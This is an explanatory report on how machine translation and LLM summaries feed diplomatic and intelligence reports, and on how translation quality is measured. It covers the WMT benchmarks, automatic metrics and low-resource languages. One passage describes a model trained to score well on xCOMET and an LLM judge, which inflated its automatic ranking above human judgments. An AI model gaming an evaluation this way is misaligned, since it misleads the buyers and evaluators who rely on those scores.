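# Reliability of machine translation and summarization in diplomatic and intelligence reporting

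## How foreign-language material becomes a report

Machine translation (MT) is translation by software. Foreign ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies have relied on it for decades to handle text in languages that most of their staff cannot read. More recently they have added large language models (LLMs), the general text models behind chatbots, which can translate, summarize or label documents. These tools are reliable if the report that a minister or commander reads matches what the original speaker or writer said.

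Foreign-language material goes through several steps before it becomes a report, and each can go wrong in its own way. Public evidence on how often this happens is patchy. Most of it comes from open benchmarks and a few user studies, because agencies rarely publish how their systems perform on classified material. The process itself is not much better documented, so this section describes a composite. It is based mainly on the US intelligence workflow that Martindale (2022) set out in *A (Proposed) User Study on MT-Enabled Scanning*, drawing on 20 years' experience of machine translation in the US government. Some of the other stages are based on tools that the State Department and NATO have disclosed.

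### From source text to finished report

The first step is collection. An embassy clips the local press, or an agency intercepts messages or copies a seized hard drive. The material in its original language is called the source text. If it is speech, a listener or speech-recognition software transcribes it. The recording stays on file, but most people who handle the material later work from the transcript, where a misheard name looks the same as a correct one.

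The next step is triage, which means sorting a large volume of material to find what deserves a closer look. *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025) describes how this works in US intelligence analysis. There is too much text for people who know the language to read, so analysts who know the subject but not the language read MT output instead. They mark each document as relevant or as "NTR" (nothing to report). The source text may appear beside the translation, but they cannot read it. If they mark an irrelevant document as relevant, it takes up some of a translator's time. If they mark a relevant document NTR, it probably goes no further, and nobody later in the process can notice that it is missing.

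Relevant documents go to a human translator, often with a short note from the analyst on what they seem to be about. For US agencies, the translator may be a colleague or may work for the FBI-managed National Virtual Translation Center, whose vetted linguists cover more than 120 languages. This is the only stage at which the workflow guarantees a reader who understands the source text.

*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) restates a distinction from 2002 between assimilation, where a reader only wants the gist and can tolerate flaws, and dissemination, where the text passes to other people and has to be better. Triage falls under assimilation, while an official translation is meant for dissemination. A standing risk is that output made for triage ends up being used for dissemination.

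After translation, a person or an LLM summarizes the text, normally from the English and sometimes along with dozens of others. An LLM can instead summarize the foreign text directly in English, which saves a step but leaves no full translation to check the summary against. Some material also gets a sentiment label. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists sentiment analysis among the methods the alliance uses to monitor public information. A label reduces a text to a word or a score, and it is based on a translation or summary unless the software analyzed the original.

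The analyst drafts from translations, summaries, labels and earlier reports. The source text is still on file, and a language-enabled analyst (one who can read it) could go back to it. Whether anyone does depends on time and the agency's checking rules. The agency then issues the finished report as checked and ready for decision-makers. Its readers see only text in their own language and, at most, a reference to the original.

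In US practice, analysts do not report from MT output until a language-enabled analyst has verified it, and Martindale and Carpuat recommend keeping this requirement. In earlier slides, Martindale called reporting straight from MT "not currently acceptable but tempting", since it would let an agency get through more material and the output often looks good enough. One risk is a wrong figure or unit, which does not affect whether a document is relevant but matters a great deal in a report that repeats it.

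### Rules, neural networks and language models

The oldest approach, rule-based MT, dates from the 1950s. People write dictionaries and grammar rules, and software applies them. NATO (2023), in an account of its translation service's plans, gives the usual explanation for the method's disappointing results, that grammar has as many exceptions as rules. Statistical MT followed in the 1980s and used millions of words of text to choose the most likely translation. It worked well on scientific and technical writing but badly on colloquial language.

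NATO dates the arrival of neural machine translation (NMT) to 2016. An NMT system is a neural network trained on sentences paired with human translations. It encodes each word of a new sentence, in context, as a long list of numbers, then writes the translation one word or word-piece at a time, choosing a likely next piece based on the source text and the output so far. NLLB-200, a free model that covers 200 languages, works this way. An LLM also writes piece by piece, but it is trained mostly to predict the next piece of ordinary text, and it translates when prompted. It can therefore also follow a glossary, shorten the text or soften the wording, and it may soften the wording without being asked.

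Errors in rule-based translation tend to be visible where they occur. Motrans, a rule-based system that the US government maintains, separates alternatives with a slash when a word is ambiguous, as in "who/when" for one Persian word. When it splits a run-together phrase, it prints a plus sign, as in "long live+Hizbollah". The output is ugly, but each piece of it corresponds to particular words in the source text.

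Neural systems leave no such seams. When the Persian gives the network little to go on, it fills the gap with whatever usually comes next in well-formed English. Martindale and Carpuat note that the gain in fluency brought a higher risk of output detached from the meaning of the input, and that this risk has persisted in LLMs. Martindale's slides illustrate the problem with a message whose writer will miss lunch to brief a general on a project called HIGH NOON. One version reads "I want to go to lunch at noon, but I generally have to", which is nearly smooth English but omits the project. The clue to the project is still there in a rough word-by-word version that is barely English: "Want lunch but general high/very noon talk with/about".

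Neural machine translation (NMT) is still considerably better on average than rule-based translation, but readers can no longer tell the bad sentences from the good ones by their style, which was most of the evidence available to readers who don't know the source language.

### Systems in use

CyberTrans has served US intelligence analysts since the late 1990s. In *Multilingual Processing for Operational Users*, Miller, Reeder and colleagues describe it, as of about 2001, as a common front end that identifies a document's language, repairs its character encoding and missing accents, and passes it to one of several translation engines. At that time it handled 4,500 to 6,000 requests a month in up to 30 languages, mainly for scanning and filtering. In July 2001 it opened to all users of BICES, NATO's battlefield intelligence network. The BICES team also planned to machine-translate report titles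 and summaries into English catalogue entries, so finding a report would have depended on the translation of its title. In 2025, Martindale and Carpuat described CyberTrans as available to analysts throughout the US intelligence community, with Motrans still among its engines.

StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot, runs on a commercial LLM, so staff can translate a text, summarize it and draft the cable about it in one window. The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the US government, put $18.2 million into it from May 2024. The argument for funding it was the department's volume of paperwork. The fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI* cites an average of 6,300 diplomatic cables a day in 2023, alongside media summaries and structured reports, from a department with more than 270 posts.

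By June 2026, according to MeriTalk, StateChat had over 62,000 users. The 98% adoption rate often cited with this figure is the share of diplomatic posts using it, not of the department's roughly 80,000 employees. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* reports that users save two hours a week on average and projects nearly two million hours saved in 2026. But two hours a week for 62,000 people would come to more than six million hours a year, so either many of them use it rarely or the estimates are based on different groups. Neither estimate measures whether the output was right.

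StateChat's security clearance lets it draw on cables and internal reports, according to a ChatGPT-compiled rendition of the U.S. Department of State's guide for other agencies, *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026). The rendition also describes an earlier pilot that digitized, translated and extracted data from more than 115,000 documents, but the benefits it lists are in lease accounting, not political reporting. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) notes that the guide's appendix also covers Northstar, a media analytics platform, and SMART, a set of correspondence tools.

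In early 2026, the State Department quickly replaced the model behind StateChat after President Trump directed agencies on February 27 to drop products from the AI company Anthropic. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), citing an internal document, reported that the department had moved from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The switch moved the model's training data cutoff back 13 months, from June 2025 (according to the document) to May 2024 (according to an anonymous source). Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a memo saying that StateChat would use GPT-4.1 "for now".

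When the user supplies the text, a model's cut-off date matters mainly for what the text leaves out. Training data that end in May 2024 contain no record of Bashar al-Assad's fall that December. A model trained on them may therefore supply the wrong name when translating or summarizing a later article that mentions only "the president" in Damascus. The switch also made StateChat a different system under the same name, so an accuracy test from before March 2026 would not carry over to the version that followed.

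NATO has been more cautious with its official texts. In September 2023 its headquarters translation service was preparing to use NMT between English and French, the alliance's two official languages, after training it on NATO's own syntax and agreed terminology. Human translators would verify the output. The reason given was political, since committees may negotiate for hours over one word and sometimes choose an ambiguous one on purpose. Software that picks the most likely reading is badly suited to preserving such ambiguity. In a later, undated vacancy notice, NATO sought a computational linguist to keep adapting the MT system, follow developments in LLMs and train headquarters staff who use the tools, which suggests that the tools had spread beyond the translators' office.

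Elsewhere in NATO, software already does some of the sorting. A program called AI FELIX tags formal incoming correspondence by author, classification and subject and routes it to the right team. According to a project sheet from NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023), it takes an average of 27 seconds per document, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for a person. AIDA, a chatbot on NATO's classified network, answers questions using hundreds of thousands of files and cites the ones it used. The citations help readers check its answers, though a cited file may itself be a translation or a summary. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a contract for Google to supply a classified cloud to the joint NATO–Ukraine centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Google's isolated version of that cloud includes MT and its Gemini LLM.

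The translation departments of the European Commission and the European Parliament also use MT to give their human translators draft segments. Diamandopolis (2025), in *The Role and Challenges of Using Technology in Intelligence*, a paper from Romania's national intelligence academy, describes the same practice in many professional fields, where a person who knows both languages corrects an MT draft, a step called post-editing. In the United States, the Pentagon has deployed a platform from the company LILT across the Army, Navy and Air Force to translate text, video and audio, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD CDAO's AI Language Initiative Speeds Mission Support at WHINSEC* (2026).

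### The case for using it

The main argument for machine translation is volume. IARPA (2021), the US intelligence community's research agency, says that quadrillions of words are written and spoken around the world every day, and points to the need for languages such as Kazakh, Swahili and Pashto as well as Chinese and Russian. Hiring cannot easily fix the shortage of linguists. Miller and colleagues argued a quarter of a century ago that no analyst can know every language that bears on a topic, and no agency can keep translators on call in all of them. Neither source estimates the size of the shortage. The title of the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) suggests doubt that AI can fill the gap in war zones.

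Speed comes second, and claims about it vary considerably. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) tells American diplomats that AI can reduce several days of analytical work to an afternoon. It also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, which found that AI users saved 5.4% of their time.

The volume of foreign-language text is a strong argument for using machine translation (MT) in triage. Without MT, nobody would read most of that text, so even a flawed translation is better than none. The argument is weaker at the drafting stage, when the relevant documents are few enough for a translator to read. MT still saves time then, but its errors go straight into the report.

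### How small losses add up

Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose a detail in the source text, such as the "reportedly" in front of a claim, has to pass through transcription, translation, summary and drafting, and each stage independently keeps it 95% of the time. The chance that it survives all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. At 99% per stage, the chance would be about 96%.

The assumption that each stage loses details independently is a simplification. If no two stages lost the same details, the losses would add up and 80% of the details would survive. If every stage lost the same ones, 95% would survive. Real chains probably fall somewhere between, because an obscure name or a bit of slang is hard to handle at every stage. These figures also don't measure the harm done when a stage adds something, such as an invented sentence.

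*Bootstrapping Multilingual Intent Models via Machine Translation for Dialog Automation* (2018) measured part of this process, though in customer service rather than intelligence and with the machine translation of its day. People labelled what Spanish speakers wanted from an automated dialogue system. Spanish-speaking labellers working from machine transcripts got 24.4% wrong, and English speakers working from machine translations of those transcripts got 33.9% wrong. After someone who could read Spanish post-edited the translations, the English speakers' error rate fell to 25.9%. Post-editing thus removed 8 of the 9.5 percentage points of error that translation had added. The other 24.4 points were there before translation, so correcting the English could not have removed them.

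## How translation accuracy is measured

In the customer-service study, every request had one right label, so the researchers could count mistakes. Translations are harder to score because two good translators can word the same sentence differently. Researchers either ask people who know both languages to mark the errors or use software that predicts those people's judgments. Both methods are meant mainly for ranking systems, whereas an analyst with one intercept needs to know whether that particular translation is right.

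### Marking errors by hand

The most detailed scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator compares the output with the source text and highlights each stretch of words that is wrong. Each error gets a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and a severity, major or minor. A formula then adds up the marks. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, a study from Apple, use the standard weights:

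penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors

The weights come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study in which professional translators marked the output of ten top systems, with human translations counted among the ten. Some automatic scores did better than crowd workers, people hired online to rate translations, so the choice of who marks the translations matters a lot.

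Suppose two systems translate a 1,000-word communiqué. Translation A has eight minor style errors, so its penalty is 8. Translation B reads well but omits the "not" from "the government will not recognize the result". That is one major error, so its penalty is 5. B scores better, even though A gets the facts right and B would lead a reader to report the opposite of the government's position.

Giving major errors a larger weight doesn't solve the problem, because enough style errors can still outweigh a major one. If a major error counted for 9 points, translation B would score worse than translation A but better than a version of A with ten style errors. It is more useful to ask for the number of major errors, which is zero for A and one for B.

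Averages make the error even harder to see. The best-known public test, run by the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), reports MQM penalties per passage, usually a paragraph or so. If the communiqué has ten paragraphs, A averages 0.8 points and B 0.5. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 1.9 for human translations from English to Korean, so both versions of the communiqué look excellent by comparison.

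For most languages, WMT25 used a simpler scheme called Error Span Annotation (ESA). The annotator still highlights errors and labels them major or minor, but doesn't categorize them, and then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. Highlighting is meant to make the annotator look closely before choosing a score, but the score isn't calculated from the highlighted errors. The annotator can therefore consider the effect of the missing "not" and score that paragraph 20. But if the other nine paragraphs get 100, translation B averages 92, the same as translation A with eight paragraphs at 90 and two at 100.

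### Scoring by software

The oldest kind of automatic score compares the output with a human translation of the same text, called the reference. One example, chrF, measures how many short sequences of characters the two share. It takes little compute and works in any language, but it gives lower scores to correct translations that are worded differently from the reference. A missing "not" in a hundred-word paragraph would barely change the score.

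COMET is meant to assess whether a translation preserves meaning. A multilingual language model turns the source text, the machine translation and the reference translation into lists of numbers, which a small neural network converts into a single score. Its developers train it on thousands of past human ratings, so its score predicts the rating a human would give. A later version, xCOMET, also highlights the words it identifies as errors. Almaghout and colleagues note that such metrics do poorly on languages and subjects that the training ratings did not cover.

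An agency translating a new intercept has no reference translation, so it can only use quality estimation, which is software that scores a translation without one. CometKiwi, a version of COMET, works this way. The more common method now is to have an LLM, known as an LLM judge, score the output against the source text. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, built a cheap judge from GPT-5.4 that scores each segment without giving an explanation. A cut-off then sorts the segments into error-free and faulty. They chose a setup that still worked if the best cut-off moved a little, because WMT was changing its human scoring method and nobody knew what the new best cut-off would be. An agency that sets its cut-off on web text and then applies it to phone calls has the same problem, and probably a worse one.

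*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, reproduces results from the WMT26 quality evaluation task that show how closely several of these methods follow human judgment.

| Method | What it reads | Single passages | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | source text, output | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| chrF | output, reference | 0.601 | 0.890 |
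| COMET | source text, output, reference | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| CometKiwi | source text, output | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The third column shows how closely the gap between the software's scores for two translations of the same passage correlates with the gap between people's scores. The last column shows roughly how often the software and people rank two systems in the same order. Every method does better on whole systems than on single passages, since errors average out over hundreds of texts. An automatic score is therefore a decent guide to which system to buy, but a weaker guide to whether a given paragraph is safe to rely on. chrF may have done well partly because the WMT26 references were mostly machine output that people had post-edited (WMT, 2026). Such references probably share more wording with the output of the systems under test.

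Lavie and colleagues, who ran that task, subtitled their findings *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. If such models are competitive, an agency could run a good evaluator on its own classified network.

It would be especially bad for intelligence work if automatic quality scores penalized omissions less than additions, because a reader without the source text cannot see that something is missing. At WMT26 Maksim Silchenko presented QEbreak, a preregistered audit of this question. *AskQE* (2025) reports relevant figures from an experiment with planted errors. For English to Spanish, xCOMET without a reference gave 0.882 to translations with a harmless synonym swapped in, 0.885 to those with a harmful addition and 0.870 to those with a critical omission. Only a changed meaning lowered the score much, to 0.712.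 Critical omissions also scored slightly worse than harmful additions in French and Hindi, and on MetricX, a rival metric.

These figures don't show that omissions lower the score less than additions do. In Spanish and French, though, both lower it about as little as a synonym does. A dropped "not" is an omission that reverses the meaning, so it could score near 0.87 or near 0.71. LLM judges are not clearly better at detecting omissions. In Almaghout and colleagues' data, two people's omission marks overlapped by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the four LLMs overlapped with people by 0.06 to 0.15, and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.30.

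### The 2025 and 2026 tests

WMT25 compared 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 LLMs and online services that the organizers added. The organizers picked the news, social media and speech texts that software rated hardest to translate, because strong systems had started to get similar scores on easier ones. Human evaluators scored around 18 to 20 systems in each of 16 language pairs.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first or tied for first among the machines in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that had them. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported seven of 11 a year earlier. These results do not show that machines have overtaken translators, because the human versions came from commercial agencies and did not go through the checks that a sworn translation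 gets. Kocmi and colleagues think that the annotators' taste in style may have played a part. Which scored higher also varied by language. In Icelandic the human translation scored 87.5 and Gemini 77.6, while in Russian Gemini scored 83.4 and the human translation 70.5.

Speech was the hardest material to translate. For English to Estonian, the best system scored 71.0 on speech, 83.0 on news and 96.8 on fiction. The organizers attributed the low speech scores mainly to errors in the automatic transcripts the systems were given. Such errors are also the first loss of accuracy between an intercept and a report. The fiction had not been filtered for difficulty, so part of the gap between its score and the others comes from the choice of texts.

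Before the human scoring, the organizers combined several automatic scores into a ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small model, led it in every language pair but one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that such a ranking might overrate systems that use quality scores to choose their output. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had gone further and trained it to earn high marks from xCOMET and an LLM judge, which are similar to the scores in the ranking. Human annotators put it fifth in Icelandic and between eighth and twelfth in Japanese. It was still the best of the small open models in ten pairs, so the training did help, but less than the automatic scores implied. Buyers who rely on a system's COMET score therefore have reason to ask whether the vendor trained it on COMET.

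WMT26, held in Budapest in November 2026, changed its human evaluation. Kocmi and colleagues presented its findings under the subtitle *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. "Contrastive" means that annotators judge several translations of the same passage together, a method set out in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). "Dynamic" means that they see weaker systems less and less often, which leaves more time to compare systems of similar quality. According to the WMT (2026) task page, the organizers planned to have people score all submitted systems except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. Ignoring an instruction, such as a glossary or a request for formal language, now counts as an error, which matters to a ministry with agreed terminology.

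Automatic scores of the WMT26 translations suggest that translation systems have improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks Wayfinder, Lumen and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 near the top. Human translations that started from a machine draft did best, with an average rank of 1.3, while those written from scratch averaged 13.3. Editing a machine draft may produce better translations, or the scoring software may give higher scores to text that resembles machine output. Only human judgments can distinguish between these explanations.

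The *Hy-MT3* figures need similar care. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the highest average score across four benchmarks, by two points, but it is also one of the two LLM judges that produced the scores. It comes fourth when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is the judge. The leading LLMs are within a few points of one another under either set of judges. On the WMT26 texts, with the first pair of judges, the six LLMs from the best-known developers score between 87 and 93 when allowed to reason first, and Microsoft's commercial translation service scores 67.

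### How far the judges agree

These measurements depend on human judgment, and human raters often disagree. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions. Human annotators fell short of that on the MQM data, and for nearly every language and type of text in the WMT25 data. Almaghout and colleagues add that the threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task. In the *Hy-MT3* report, ten annotators scored 651 Chinese–English translations on a 0–100 scale. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, so a ten-point gap between two raters means very little.

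People also miss errors. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, a study mostly from the Russian company Yandex, had three expert linguists independently mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25. On average, one expert found 47% of the errors that another had marked, and 65% of the severe ones. The corresponding figures for the original WMT annotators were 12% and 27%. The experts used a finer scheme, which tends to produce more marks. That explains some of the gap for all errors but little of the gap for severe ones.

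Coarse marking can also make systems look equal when they are not. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that WMT's scores put seven of eight systems in one group with no significant differences, while a finer scheme sorted the same eight into seven groups. Under the finer scheme, machine output still scored higher than the human reference on accuracy.

Whether LLM judges do better depends on the setup. Almaghout and colleagues tested four LLMs, none newer than early 2026, with a single prompt and little or no reasoning. Depending on the model, people agreed with one another significantly better than the LLM agreed with them in 20 to 32 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, while the LLM did better in three to eight. Popov and colleagues combined three newer LLMs and gave them carefully marked examples. This system found 60% of the errors that experts had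 identified and 82% of the severe ones, with about as many false alarms as a human expert and at a twentieth of the cost.

LLM judges can still make mistakes that human annotators don't. About 60% of the WMT25 translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Human annotators scored those translations zero. The LLMs in Almaghout and colleagues' study gave them high marks, even though they were prompted to score the wrong variety as zero.

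### What the tests leave out

Human evaluators scored 16 language pairs at WMT25, and 23 are planned for WMT26, but none involves translation into English, which is what agencies in Washington or London mostly need. Systems may well do better into English, since they are trained on more of it than of any other language, but these results cannot confirm that. A high score in one language is also weak evidence of quality in another, because each language has its own annotators and its own mix of systems.

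The test texts also differ from diplomatic and intelligence traffic. WMT25's English material included opinion articles, threads from the social network Mastodon, a piece of amateur fiction and YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds. The organizers chose subjects that annotators could judge without special knowledge. A diplomatic cable depends on agreed phrases and sometimes on deliberate vagueness. A phone intercept has worse sound than most YouTube videos and records speakers who know each other and leave a lot unsaid.

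Coded speech is a problem for error marking. If a smuggler says "the wedding is on Friday" and means a shipment, a literal translation is perfect under MQM and ESA, and an annotator who hasn't seen the case file would find nothing to mark.

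## Accuracy in languages with little training data

Translation systems learn mainly from text that people have already translated, and most of the world's 7,000 languages have very little of it. Researchers call these low-resource languages. They matter a lot to agencies because they usually have few available translators too, so machine output may be all that anyone reads.

The threshold for calling a language "low-resource" is a convention. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna et al., 2026), which presents a family of Meta translation models covering more than 1,600 languages, sets it at one million translated sentence pairs. Across 1,560 languages, one model's translation quality was clearly better above a million pairs. Quality also improved at about 40,000 pairs, which is roughly what a language has from a Bible translation and one other source.

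### Why scarce data hurts

The number of pairs is only a rough guide to accuracy. Some languages with fewer than 1,000 pairs did about as well as languages with far more, probably because they closely resemble a language with plenty of text. A few with more than a million did badly. Alastruey and colleagues suspect that the cause was text that was poor or covered too few subjects, an unusual script, or mislabeled data, such as an Arabic dialect labeled simply as Arabic.

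Accuracy also depends on the subject of the text. The Bible exists in over 2,000 languages, and its numbered verses make it easy to pair up sentences, so it is widely used to train systems for languages with little data. Its vocabulary is narrow and often archaic, and it lacks modern terms such as "drone".

Translation models probably lack Uzbek text that contains military terms alongside a translation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay on warzone languages gives Uzbek as an example of a language that wholly lacks military terminology, but that can't be literally right, since Uzbekistan has an army. Similarly, if the name of a village or a militia commander never appears in the training text, a model is likely to substitute a better-known name with a similar spelling.

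Scarcity also affects how a model cuts up words. An LLM works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Common English words usually have a token of their own, while a word in a scarce language may break into many fragments that mean little by themselves. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, measured this with a token activation rate, the share of the vocabulary that a sample of text in one language uses:

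token activation rate = different tokens in the sample ÷ all tokens in the vocabulary

A set of 3,000 Arabic sentences used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens available to Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese LLM, or 1.63%. Among 13 languages, Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew used a notably low share of the available tokens in nearly every model.

Qian and Scherrer then ran 15 models on 22 language pairs and compared the rates with COMET scores. Most of the LLMs did worse on Arabic–Hebrew, English–Tamil and Khmer–English, the pairs that involve those three languages. For every model but one, the correlation between rate and score was between 0.47 and 0.72, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. Many models also scored lower when the two languages were grammatically further apart.

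Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that this doesn't show that poor splitting causes bad translation. The rate depends only on the tokenizer, the component that splits the text, so two models with the same tokenizer get the same rate for Khmer even if only one has trained on much Khmer. A low rate is better evidence that the developers had little text in the language, but even that relationship is loose. In one model whose developers publish the make-up of its training data, Gujarati had a higher rate than Tamil despite having about a seventh as much text.

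Some LLMs can write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. Those in the study wrote more steps when translating into a language with a low rate. The extra steps were associated with better translations in two Qwen models but worse ones in DeepSeek-V3.2, so turning on reasoning does not reliably improve translations.

### Translation into English and out of it

Translating into English is easier than translating out of it, because the system has to interpret the language with little training data but not write it. When Alastruey and colleagues translated Bible verses out of English, older models' output was close to random for all but 300 to 400 languages. Meta's new models did better than that for about 1,200 languages, but every model, new or old, sometimes wrote in the wrong language.

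Alastruey and colleagues estimated how people would rate translations from each language into English by extrapolating from an automatic score on the Gospel of John. Meta's best model reached a "passable" level, at which it conveys the core meaning of most sentences, for 440 of the 1,560 languages. NLLB-200, Meta's earlier model, reached it for 221. Each model reached the higher "good" level for about 130. They describe their models as close to solving the "understanding" half of translation, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

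The estimates may even be too high. LLMs almost certainly have the English Gospel of John in their training data, so a model could reproduce a verse from memory after only partly recognizing it, which it could not do with an intercepted message.

An agency might try to improve a general model by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the task), but the usual method can make translation into English worse. In *NiuTrans.LMT*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the training examples. Good human translations in languages with little training data come largely from collections in which translators put the same few thousand sentences into many languages. Developers train on every pair in both directions, so when the model translates into English, the same English sentence is the right answer to dozens of different inputs. The model learns to produce familiar English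 sentences and relies less on the source text.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B this way raised its average COMET score from 56.8 to 77.5 for translation from English into low-resource languages. For translation into English, the score fell from 75.4 to 73.8 for low-resource languages and from 86.1 to 80.0 for languages with a moderate amount of data. The output was still fluent but less faithful to the source text. Luo and colleagues fixed this by keeping only 5% of the into-English examples from those collections, which raised the low-resource score to 80.7. Training the model beforehand on a large body of multilingual text brought it to 86.0.

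Alastruey and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned on difficult languages. For a group of five (Burmese, Tigrinya, Swahili, Oromo and Lingala), translation into English fell from 48.4 to 42.7 on chrF++, a variant of chrF that also compares whole words. Leaving the model unchanged and adding similar sentences from a store of past translations to the prompt instead raised the group's score to 54.0. For the 20 hardest languages, this method raised the score from 29.9 to 36.2. It suits an agency well, since its old translations can serve as the store and contain names and terms that public text lacks.

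Larger models do not always translate these languages better. On FLORES+, a standard set of test sentences, NLLB-200 scored 50.9 on chrF++ for translation from low-resource languages into English, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, an LLM dozens of times larger, scored 42.9. On Meta's newer test set, the two scored about the same. An agency with limited hardware on its classified network may therefore lose little accuracy by using a small specialized system for these languages.

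### What human raters found

Automatic scores are weakest in languages like these, so Meta's human evaluation is better evidence. Raters scored 854 sentences in each of 57 translation directions, twice over: once for a system based on Meta's new models and once for the strongest of several open models from other developers. Three people rated each sentence from 1 to 5, and the median counted. The guidelines define the scale roughly like this:

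- 1: the two texts share very little, or the translation contains invented or untranslated text.
- 2: they share some details, but something important is wrong or missing. "Flight to London" becomes "Flight from London", or Valencia becomes Valladolid.
- 3: they mostly match, and only unimportant details differ. "Table for 3 adults" becomes "Table for 3".
- 4: the translation is a close paraphrase.
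- 5: the meaning, tone and emphasis all match.

In the results, "high" covers languages with at least a million sentence pairs and "low" covers the rest.

| From → to | Directions | Meta's new system | Strongest other open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| high → high | 16 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| low → high | 15 | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| high → low | 18 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| low → low | 8 | 2.96 | 2.66 |
| all | 57 | 3.38 | 2.67 |

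The second row is closest to what agencies need. Meta's system did better in 12 of those 15 directions, but it gained 0.57 points, less than half the 1.38 points it gained in the opposite direction. Translation from languages with little training data already partly worked, and the new models improved it moderately, while translation into those languages had barely worked before.

Where the mean is near 3, a reader should expect good sentences mixed with wrong ones, because about 30% of ratings across all the directions were very low and another 30% very high. Even a rating of 3, which suggests a mostly correct sentence with small slips, can hide a serious error, because the guidelines treat some changes of tense as minor. One of their examples of a 3 turns "the train had already left" into "the train will have already left". In a sentence about a convoy, the same error would lead an analyst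 to report that it had yet to leave when it had already gone.

The averages also leave out the worst cases, because the researchers dropped several translation directions after more than 80% of the first batch of ratings came back at the lowest score. Among the directions they kept, both systems mostly scored 1 when translating from Purépecha, an indigenous language of Mexico, into Spanish, and from Hausa into Central Kanuri in Arabic script.

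The results may still understate the accuracy an agency could get. Only one of the 57 translation directions involved English, and Meta's automatic scores for the same source languages were higher for translation into English than into other major languages. The rival systems were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the comparison does not show how the best commercial LLMs would perform. Coverage is also uneven. For example, Meta's automatic tests include Amharic, but people did not rate it.

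### Dialects and scripts

Sylheti, a variety of Bangla with about 11 million speakers, has almost no large collections of text. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) tested five LLMs on translation between Sylheti and standard Bangla. When translating into Sylheti, the models often used Bangla words instead of Sylheti ones. Many of the WMT25 translations into Egyptian Arabic had the same fault.

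Translation into Bangla scored much better than translation into Sylheti on automatic measures, with output that shared about two thirds more words with the reference translations. But when people marked the errors, translation into Bangla had the higher penalty, 3.02 against 2.54 with a plain prompt. One possible reason is that Sylheti has no settled spelling, so a correct Sylheti translation may share few exact words with the reference, and the automatic score would then exaggerate the gap.

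Prama and colleagues also compared four ways of prompting the models: a plain instruction, five worked examples, a request to reason step by step, and a long prompt with Sylheti grammar rules, a dictionary of about 2,260 words and a final check for natural wording. Annotators found hallucinations, meaning fluent output that the source text does not support, in 15–17% of translations with the first three methods and in 12.6–13.8% with the long prompt.

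All five models improved, but the gain was about 26 bad translations instead of 32 in a sample of 200 sentences, which could be chance for any single model. Part of the dictionary came from the same collection as the test sentences, though not from those sentences themselves, so it would probably help less with text from elsewhere. Even with the dictionary, roughly one translation in eight contained something invented. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and neither language was English, so the exact rates may not apply to an agency's current system.

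Chat messages are harder still. People spell words as they say them, switch languages mid-sentence and sometimes change alphabets. Egyptians, for example, often type Arabic in Latin letters, which Meta's language list includes as a separate entry. A system trained on formal text may treat such a message as a different language.

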